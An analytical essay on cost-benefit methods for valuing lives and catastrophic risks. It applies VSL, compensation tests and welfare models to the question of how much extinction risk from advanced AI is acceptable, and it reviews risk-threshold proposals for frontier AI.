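The VSL is also a price for small changes, since its formula is a ratio of two slopes. Consider again the woman with $1 million whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth divided by $10,000, and who cares nothing about money after her death. Her VSL is $4.6 million. Suppose that she faces no other danger. To be rid of a risk of death *x*, she would pay a sum *P* that satisfies

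ln[(w − P)/10,000] = (1 − x) ln(w/10,000)

and to take on the same risk she would demand a sum *A* that satisfies

(1 − x) ln[(w + A)/10,000] = ln(w/10,000)

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $46 | $46 | $46 |
| 1 in 100 | $46,000 | $45,000 | $48,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $461,000 | $369,000 | $668,000 |
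| 1 in 2 | $2.3 million | $900,000 | $99 million |
| Certain | $4.6 million | $990,000 | No sum is enough |

The three figures agree for everyday risks, so regulators can use one VSL without worrying much about whether people must pay for safety or be paid to give it up. For large risks the figures diverge widely. She can pay no more than she owns to avoid a risk, but the compensation she would demand for accepting it has no such limit, because she can enjoy the money only if she survives, and the higher the risk, the less each promised dollar is worth to her. For a 90% risk of death, she would want about a trillion trillion dollars.

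The exact figures depend on an invented utility function, but the pattern does not. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) derives the same pattern from a simpler model, in which utility is proportional to wealth and money has no value after death. A person with wealth *w* and a chance *p* of surviving would need a payment of xw/(p − x) to accept an extra risk *x*. This payment grows without limit as *x* approaches *p*, the point at which death is certain. But a parent who cares what she leaves her children might accept a finite sum even for certain death.

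Suppose a project would benefit outsiders by $500 billion but has an even chance of killing all 100,000 residents of a city, each in this woman's position. Multiplying 50,000 expected deaths by the VSL gives a cost of $230 billion, so the project passes. It also passes if the residents must buy their safety, since they would pay at most $90 billion to stop it, but it fails if they already have a right to their safety, since they would require $9.9 trillion to accept it. Which of these the analyst assumes made no practical difference when the risk was 1 in 100,000. If the project endangered the whole world, there would also be no outsiders to pay the compensation.

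### Does it matter whether the victim is known?

*Trying to Value a Life*, by the philosopher John Broome (1978), shows that unlimited compensation causes trouble even when only one person dies. It takes the compensation test in its least controversial form, in which the winners really do pay the losers. If a project will immediately kill a known person who can't leave money to anyone, no payment can compensate that person. The cost is infinite, and the project fails the test even if it would spare millions of people great suffering. Broome thought a single death could not outweigh everything else.

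Economists had avoided this result by valuing the risk before anyone knew who would die, as the VSL does. Broome objected that a particular person will still die, and that the cost is finite only because that person doesn't know they will be the victim. He imagined a computer that has already identified the victims and put their names in a sealed box. The project passes the cost-benefit test while the box stays shut, but would fail by an infinite margin if anyone opened it. The method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. In another example, officials consider closing the only clinic for a fatal disease. They know from laboratory tests who has the disease but haven't told the patients, who would therefore accept a small sum for what they think is a small risk.

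E. J. Mishan, whose 1969 book Broome was criticising, had defended the usual method by arguing that economists must accept each person's own judgement of her interests, including her judgement about how to act when she knows little. This is a good defence of building an ordinary road, because nobody can name the victims in advance, the risk to each person is tiny, and almost everyone can expect to gain overall. The argument doesn't justify what the officials at the clinic are doing, because they are exploiting people's ignorance when they could inform them by letter.

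Hammitt and Treich trace the paradox to adding up money without adjusting for what it is worth to each person. Suppose, in their model, that two people have $100,000 each and face no other danger. A project would give each of them $30,000 but raise their risk of death by an average of 20 percentage points. If they know only the average, each wants $25,000 in compensation, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them bears a 40% risk and the other none, the first wants about $66,700 and the second nothing. The average is then about $33,300, so the project fails. Yet the project raises average expected utility by 4% in both cases.

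The endangered person asks for so much partly because she has only a 60% chance of living to spend the money. Weighting each person's compensation by their chance of surviving gives an average cost of $20,000 with or without the information, so the paradox disappears. Hammitt and Treich report that in 1982 Ulph attributed the paradox to the choice of a utilitarian welfare function, but their own solution is also utilitarian.

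Broome had considered this repair and noticed that it fails at certainty, where the analyst must multiply an infinite sum by zero. One could ask instead what loss of money would leave the victim as badly off as death. For the woman in the table this is $990,000, but Broome saw no real way to use such figures in practice. He concluded that a compensation test can never evaluate a project that causes a death. He did not think this made life infinitely valuable. If governments paid compensation in roses, many harms would have an infinite cost in roses, and people would conclude only that roses were a poor measure.

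More than forty years later, Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, gave a simpler explanation. Under expected utility theory, a 50% risk of death is half as bad as certain death, so the harm grows in proportion to the risk. Compensation grows faster than the risk because money becomes worth less to the person, so measuring harm by compensation is like using a rod that is "constantly varying in length". This explanation seems right. The error comes from measuring harm in money, not from adding up risks, and it is negligible when the risks are small.

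In 1982, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board assessed radiation leaks by the compensation people would require for the risk, and found it much better for a given number of deaths to be spread across the whole country than to fall on people living beside a nuclear plant. Broome accepts that spreading the risk may also be fairer, but he thinks this would match the Board's conclusion only by coincidence, because the required compensation rises with concentrated risk for reasons that have nothing to do with fairness.

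People's choices depend on when they decide, even when no money is involved. Gould and Thaler describe how a society's preferences before it knows who will fall ill conflict with its preferences afterwards, even if it knew the number of patients all along. A government planning a very large change therefore can't treat early consent as final, since the people who turn out to lose may have good reason to withdraw it.

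### When a change and its undoing both pass

The compensation test can also give contradictory results even when no one dies. Broome recounts that Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another can pass the test and so can the move back.

Suppose Maya likes a bottle of wine twice as much as a loaf of bread, and Tom likes a loaf twice as much as a bottle. Each unit of a person's favourite good gives them 2 points, and each unit of the other good gives them 1. Their island now produces 10 bottles and 2 loaves. Tom has 9 bottles and both loaves, so he scores 13, and Maya has one bottle, so she scores 2. A plan to replace the vineyards with wheat would change output to 2 bottles and 10 loaves. Maya would then have both bottles and 9 loaves, for a score of 13, and Tom would have one loaf, for a score of 2.

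The plan passes the test because the new output could be divided so that both are better off than they are now. Maya could have the two bottles and Tom the ten loaves, for scores of 4 and 20. But nobody has to carry out this redistribution. Once the wheat is growing and Maya is rich, a proposal to restore the vineyards also passes, because Maya could then have all ten bottles and Tom the two loaves. They would score 20 and 4, which is better for both than 13 and 2.

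Each economy produces goods that suit the person who is poor in it, so redistributing either economy's goods can make everyone better off than they are in the other. A small project can't cause such a reversal because it leaves incomes and prices almost unchanged, so undoing it has the same value as doing it, with the opposite sign.

A natural fix is to approve a change only if it passes the test and reversing it fails. Broome reports that Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Robin Boadway added in 1974 that even if the winners would pay more in total than the losers would need in compensation, the winners may be unable to compensate the losers. This is because analysts calculate both amounts at the prices that hold before any compensation is paid, and a very large transfer would change those prices.

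Broome's view that these results should have ended traditional CBA decades ago is too strong for bypasses and water filters, for which the contradictions are unlikely to arise. It is fair for a plan that would remake an economy, because the plan would determine both what people own and what those things are worth. Comparing people's welfare directly avoids the contradiction. If Maya's and Tom's scores measure welfare on a common scale, both economies total 15 and neither is better. In *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, Broome (2024) calls for distributional weights on willingness to pay, which bring in the same kind of comparison. But an analyst who uses them gives up the main attraction of the compensation test, which seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

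### Catastrophes with no worst case

Summing utility directly has its own problem when a change might end in disaster. In 2009, Martin Weitzman argued that under some common assumptions the expected value of protecting the future is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem, and his main example was climate change.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe will leave people with some fraction of their present consumption, and the chance of ending up below any fraction *z* is z². There is then a 1 in 100 chance that less than a tenth remains, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that less than a hundredth does. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is 100 times less likely, but with η at 2 it also makes an extra pound worth 100 times as much. Every tenfold fall therefore adds the same amount to the expected value of a pound saved for that future, and because there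 is no limit to the number of such falls, the total is infinite.

Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. Under a bell curve, it falls fast enough to keep the sum finite. Weitzman argued that people with limited data must be unsure how widely outcomes can vary, and that allowing for this uncertainty can turn a bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. More calculation can't remove the uncertainty, because the missing information concerns disasters that nobody has observed.

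Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra pound must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the value did rise this way, society should give up almost everything to remove the slightest chance of losing all consumption, whether from climate change or an asteroid, but neither people nor governments behave like this. He added that societies can learn about a danger as it develops and change course in time.

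Nordhaus is right that nobody should take the infinity literally. But making the answer finite requires a limit on how bad things can get, and the result may depend heavily on where the analyst sets it. In the simplified case with η at 3, a pound saved for the catastrophe is worth 198 pounds today if the analyst ignores outcomes in which less than a hundredth of consumption remains, and about two million pounds if the cut-off is a millionth. Analysts can't determine from markets or surveys which cut-off is right. Nordhaus's point about learning is also less reassuring when a change happens quickly or can't be undone.

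### Why large projects cannot be judged one at a time

Agencies normally evaluate one project at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach can fail for large projects even when every estimate is correct.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them, and η is 2. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent either one while the other remained a threat. Preventing either one costs 35%, so each project passes on its own. But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because losing consumption hurts more when there is less of it left. Once society has prevented one catastrophe, preventing the other is worth only about 33% of the remaining consumption but costs 35% of it. The best policy is to prevent one catastrophe and live with the other, although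 preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

The danger from one catastrophe also affects the value of preventing another. If only one of the two existed, society would give up 33% to prevent it instead of 40%. The second threat makes the future poorer, which makes protecting future consumption more valuable.

For catastrophes that can strike repeatedly, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let *w* be the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe and τ the share that prevention costs. When η is above 1, they convert both into utility terms as B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. Society should then choose the set of projects with the highest value of

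(1 + the sum of the B's) / (the product of the (1 + K)'s)

Benefits add while costs multiply, so the total cost of a long list of projects grows faster than the total benefit. Choosing the best project first and then considering the next can miss the best set. In one example, with η at 2, preventing the first catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Preventing the first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the other two scores 1.41. With *N* catastrophes there are 2^N possible sets, and in general the analyst has to compare them all.

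Projects that are individually small cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many threats, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Each project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should prevent only 17 of the threats if η is 2, and only six if η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers, using figures that they call rough and that are partly guesses. Every project passed on its own. The best policy left out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe when η was 2, but when η was 4 it included climate and left out earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism. A choice between two ordinary values of η can therefore reverse a decision about a global catastrophe. A government can't use the calculation to decide what to do about the climate, though, because the estimated 20% loss of consumption is in dispute.

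Judging projects separately still works if η is exactly 1, or if costs and benefits change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. The model also requires tails thin enough to keep expected utility finite, so it doesn't cover the disasters that worried Weitzman. But its conclusions apply to large gambles on something good as well as to threats. Research that might make everyone much richer is one such gamble. In the model, a project that costs more than it is worth on its own never belongs in the best set. An agency that looks at large projects one at a time can therefore safely refuse those that fail this test, but it can't safely approve all the rest.

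## What do these methods say when applied to advanced AI?

Advanced AI could be the kind of gamble that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't handle, because it might make everyone much richer or kill everyone. A few economists have evaluated it using Dietz and Hepburn's method, which compares total utility with and without the technology. Some of them base the value of survival on the VSL.

### How long should people run a dangerous AI?

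The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by a rate *g* for every year that people use it, but carries a yearly chance *q* of ending human life. After *T* years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−qT). To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that people choose *T* once, that all the growth and danger arrive immediately, and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is proportional to

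e^(−qT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of use risks losing everything that life is worth, at an expected cost of q × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth g × c × u′(c). People should therefore keep the AI running as long as

v(c) < g/q, where v(c) = u(c)/[c × u′(c)]

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

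Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today. A VSL of $10 million, spread over the forty years a 40-year-old might still live, is $250,000 a year, about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes. If *g* is 10% and *q* is 1%, *g*/*q* is 10, and people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature parameter η. With log utility (η = 1), v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, measured as a multiple of its present level. It reaches 10 when the logarithm reaches 4, which takes forty years and makes people 55 times richer. With η = 2, v is 7 times the same multiple, minus 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times its present level.

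| Curvature (η) | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/q falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, and no one can currently measure such a risk well enough to tell them apart.

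With log utility, this model implies that if the AI were safer, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%, people should run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction in return for consumption about a million times higher. It is hard to believe that anyone should take that gamble, which is a good reason to doubt that log utility applies to such extreme wealth. Jones prefers values of η above 1, as do many economists.

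The answer also differs between rich and poor. With η at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would switch the AI on at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse to switch it on at any yearly risk above about 0.8%. A planner who uses the average value would either expose richer people to a risk they would reject or deny poorer people one they would accept.

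### Why longer lives reverse the caution

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that adopting the AI kills everyone. If people survive, annual growth rises from 2% to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI might also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk that a planner maximising total welfare would accept.

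| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only slightly, because utility has a ceiling. When η is 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so no amount of consumption could justify more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, whatever the growth rate or the discount rate. The figure in the table is half that, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

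Extra years of life have no such ceiling. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) explains that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and a death rate of 1% brings the total to 2%. If extra consumption were worth nothing, future life would then be worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate would make it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50, so the planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for the medical benefits alone. With η at 3, including all the extra wealth raises the acceptable risk by only 1.5 percentage points.

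This argument is sound within its limits, and it explains why a person with a fatal illness might reasonably want faster AI research. But several of its assumptions favour the gamble. The model holds birth rates constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster, and the planner counts the welfare of the additional people. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits.

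The most important assumption is that people must take the gamble now or never. By the same simplified arithmetic, waiting a year is at most as bad as adding half a percentage point of extinction risk, because half a percent of the population would die that year when they might otherwise have lived. If a year of safety research would reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, people should wait, even though a 20% risk would be acceptable if they had only one chance. Jones mentions that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, but his models don't include this option. The 25% to 30% limits on acceptable risk therefore apply only if nobody can make the AI any safer.

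### How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks what they should pay to make it less dangerous. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. A 1% risk is small enough for the VSL to be fairly accurate.

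The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and actual measures might remove only part of it. Jones therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending. If *s* is the share of output that people spend on safety, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Dividing the VSL by yearly consumption of about $56,000 gives a value of life of roughly 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of output.

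In the March 2025 version of his full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. He sets η at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

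Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeats the 8% figure. The average depends on the range of risks Jones used. He drew them uniformly from 0% to 2%, and when he extended the range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

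These results appear to be too high even on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output and removes two thirds of the removable risk, but the paper estimates that people would pay only 0.6 of a year's output to remove all of it. The likely cause is that the equations measure spending in decades of output and the value of life in years of output. If both were in years, even the first dollars spent would cost about $16 million per expected death avoided, well above the $10 million VSL, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.4%, or if safety measures worked better than Jones assumes. The $100,000 calculation is unaffected, but no government should base a budget on the 15.8% or the 8.1% until someone resolves this.

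### A cheaper way to buy safety

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue for large budgets without counting the value of future people, but they start from a list of specific measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in one over the next decade.

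They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation is conservative:

1. At least five ninths of the world's population would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this avoids 181,500 expected deaths.
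3. At a VSL of $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes even if the government counts only the benefit to Americans who are already alive, which is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley also check the result with QALYs. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be about half that, so the package as a whole would fail unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely.

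The package costs about $2.2 million per expected death avoided, before discounting. It is much more cost-effective than Jones's spending because Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about how much spending would reduce the risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's American output, and in Jones's baseline the same sum would reduce the risk of death by less than a tenth as much.

Neither assumption rests on much evidence. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is plausible for the package as a whole, but it is weak support for the spending on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemic defence. The pandemic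 measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to do no more than cost-benefit analysis supports. They say that treating the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not tolerate such sacrifices.

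### Why estimates of the acceptable risk differ so much

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, address much the same question as Jones's second model but reach far more cautious answers. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) In one main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts future utility at 3%. With η at 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. The paper's text gives this as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028. With η at 2, the limit is about 1 in 90,000.

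Most of the difference arises because Growiec and Prettner chose to set utility at zero when people have only a subsistence minimum. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. Jones's figure of $250,000 is based on what people demand or pay for changes in risk. The last column below uses Growiec and Prettner's formula, but with a subsistence level that makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's models.

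| Curvature (η) | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The near-zero limits therefore depend on a value of life thousands of times higher than the evidence supports. Growiec and Prettner do give a reason to be more cautious about extinction than individuals are about their own deaths. When one person dies, others survive and have children, but nothing can make up for an extinction. A planner could reasonably give extinction extra weight for this reason, but should state and defend that weight instead of letting it follow from the choice of a subsistence level.

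Their results for delayed extinction show how much discounting can reduce the weight given to future deaths. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone if it waited at least 196 years. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. Discounting utility at 3% a year gives a person alive in 196 years about 0.3% of the weight of a person alive now. Few people would defend that weighting as a judgement about how much those lives matter.

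### Which results survive a change of assumptions?

The acceptable risk of extinction ranges from about 0.001% to 95% across these models. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With η at 2, either estimate would justify refusing an AI that only raises growth to 10%, but accepting one that also halves the death rate. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, minor changes in wording had implausibly large effects on researchers' answers.

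Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on the other assumptions. In Growiec and Prettner's model, lowering it from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% with log utility, but reduces it from 0.28% to 0.08% with η at 1.5. Jones finds a similar reversal for infinite consumption with η at 2. When he gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations therefore can't tell from that alone whether to accept more risk or less.

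The case against risking extinction only for greater wealth is more robust. It holds for any growth rate, as long as η is around 2 or more and a year of life is worth several years of consumption. Most of the evidence on what people pay for safety supports the assumption about the value of a year of life. The assumption about η is more doubtful, because economists estimate η from choices about ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value consumption a thousand times higher.

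The case for cheap safety measures requires even fewer assumptions, since it needs no curvature parameter, growth forecast or weight for future people. Lowering every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would avoid about 33,000 expected deaths, worth $330 billion at a VSL of $10 million. Applying this figure to a particular measure requires evidence that the measure would reduce the risk by that much, so it may be better to spend money early on research into which measures work than to commit a large fixed share of national output.

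### Setting a limit in advance

In some industries that could kill many people, regulators instead set a maximum acceptable risk, and a company must show that its estimated risk is lower. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider whether this could work for the most capable AI systems. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator has the same ceiling for risk to the public as the Health and Safety Executive, 1 in 10,000 a year, and regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

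The 1% yearly risk at which Jones's planner would run the AI is 100 times the British nuclear ceiling. Both figures could still be right, since a power station offers its neighbours much less than a 57% rise in consumption, and regulators can set looser limits for activities with greater benefits. But anyone who borrows a limit from another industry also adopts a judgement about benefits. Existing limits also differ by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

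Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that has to set its limit before estimating the risk can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets regulators treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to stay below the limit. The main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

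They therefore recommend that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company or regulator would set a limit on, for example, the added chance of a biological attack. Analysts would then trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to such an attack and estimate how capable the system would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level of ability becomes a capability threshold, which the company can test for directly. A system that crosses it needs stronger safeguards before the company continues.

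This is a reasonable way to use poor estimates, but it gives up part of the main advantage. If a threshold is only one consideration among several, a company can still exceed it and explain why the risk is acceptable this time. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could require the company to notify its regulator, which might have the power to veto the decision. That would preserve some discipline without basing the decision entirely on an unreliable number.

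AI safety policies so far rely mostly on capability thresholds. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, using either capabilities or estimates of risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define risk levels by what a model can do and allows them to add risk estimates.

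Regulators would also have to decide what each limit covers. The American regulator of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gases and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI companies release many models, and twenty releases that each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would together carry a chance of about 1 in 500. If regulators measured each model only by the danger it adds to existing ones, a company could argue that its rivals will soon create the same danger anyway. Gilson reports that Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every laboratory has a reason to race although all would be safer if they slowed down. A limit on each company's added risk would leave that incentive in place, so a regulator would need to limit the total risk.

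## Can today's preferences value a society of changed people?

Limiting the risk of catastrophe does not determine how much a successful plan would be worth. In Jones's models, AI lengthens people's lives, but their preferences stay the same. Cost-benefit analysis and QALYs both use weights based on the preferences of people today, but a large enough plan could change what people can do, what they care about, and even which people are born.

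### Better than full health

The EQ-5D questionnaire records only health problems, so a person without any gets the maximum weight of 1. A plan that doubled healthy life from 80 years to 160 would therefore give each person 160 QALYs, whether or not it also gave them new capacities, such as perfect recall or a sense of magnetic north.

Even the extra years add little value once analysts discount them. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5%, 80 years of full health are worth about 27.7 QALYs at birth, and the next 80 add only about 1.8.

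The ceiling of 1 on health weights is a convention. Bates, Mateus and Clark (2022), in *Feeling Better Than Ever*, point out that the mathematics of health appraisal allows higher weights, and that the question has hardly come up because no existing treatment makes anyone better than healthy. The public already gives some states weights below zero. An interviewer could extend the time trade-off upwards by asking how many years of ordinary full health would be as good as ten years with the new capacities. If the answer were thirteen, the weight would be 13/10, or 1.3.

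To use such weights, analysts would first need a way to describe the new states. *Health and happiness research topics*, a forum post on improving health measures, suggests replacing the EQ-5D with questionnaires that cover more of people's psychological and social lives. That would help measure loneliness, but a questionnaire written today can't list abilities that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts would also need respondents who could judge what the abilities were worth, but at first nobody would have experienced them.

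The health service would then need a new rule about what to buy. At a weight of 1.3, a healthy person gains 0.3 QALYs from each year with the new capacities, which is worth £7,500 at £25,000 per QALY. Providing them to 40 million adults at that price would cost £300 billion a year, more than the NHS in England spends in total. Bates and colleagues warn that a health service following its present rules could prescribe enhancements instead of treating the sick.

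Moving the top of the scale doesn't avoid this. If life with the new capacities counted as 1, ordinary full health would fall to 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and every healthy person would have a measurable deficit for the NHS to correct. *Drop Dead* (2020), an Office of Health Economics paper, argues that measurement theory doesn't require the scale to be anchored at death. The end points reflect a decision about what the scale is for. A ceiling at ordinary health suits a service that treats illness, but it is bad for a measure of how well a whole society could live.

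### When the plan changes what people want

The philosopher L. A. Paul began *Transformative Experience* (2014) with a woman who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and love it, but they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways.

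Paul argues that the usual method of rational decision, which is to value each possible outcome and weight it by its probability, fails for such choices. The woman can't value life as a vampire by imagining it. She also has to decide whether to judge that life by her current values or by the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like.

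Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, replied that people can treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty. If 70% of similar people who made the change rate their lives at 90 out of 100 and the other 30% rate theirs at 50, the expected rating is 78. Paul objects that someone who decides this way has replaced her own point of view with a statistic. This objection matters less for officials, who always choose on behalf of strangers. But they would struggle to get the statistic, because a society that changes all at once has nobody who changed earlier to ask. A trial would help, though its volunteers would mostly be people who expected to like the result.

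Even good evidence about how people will feel doesn't settle which set of values to use. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person should aggregate the values of her past, present and future selves, much as a group aggregates the views of its members. An option's value is a weighted average of the values those selves assign it. He leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. He gives past selves some weight partly because the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

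Take a woman of 40 who rates her present way of life at 60 and would go on doing so. By her past and present values, life under the plan rates only 40, but the plan would change her, and she would afterwards rate it at 90. If her future selves have a total weight *f*, the plan's value is

40(1 − *f*) + 90*f* = 40 + 50*f*

This exceeds 60 when *f* is above 0.4. If every year of life has the same weight and she would otherwise die at 80, *f* is 0.5 and the plan scores 65. Living longer after conversion gives a convert's approval more weight, so if the plan also extends her life to 160, *f* rises to 0.75 and the score to 77.5.

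A designer who wanted a plan to pass this test could focus on raising people's later approval of it. If the later rating rose from 90 to 100, the plan would pass with *f* at just over a third, even if nothing else improved. Pettigrew's method is a reasonable way for one person to weigh changes that she might undergo anyway. It is much less safe when someone else chooses the change and can shape the values of the people who will judge it.

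People's later approval is evidence that a plan is good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose a plan is as likely to be good as bad. If people would approve of 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, their approval raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to 75%. If the plan would make them approve whether it is good or bad, the chance stays at 50%. Satisfaction among people who have adapted to a disability is better evidence than such guaranteed approval, because nobody designed their disability to make them satisfied.

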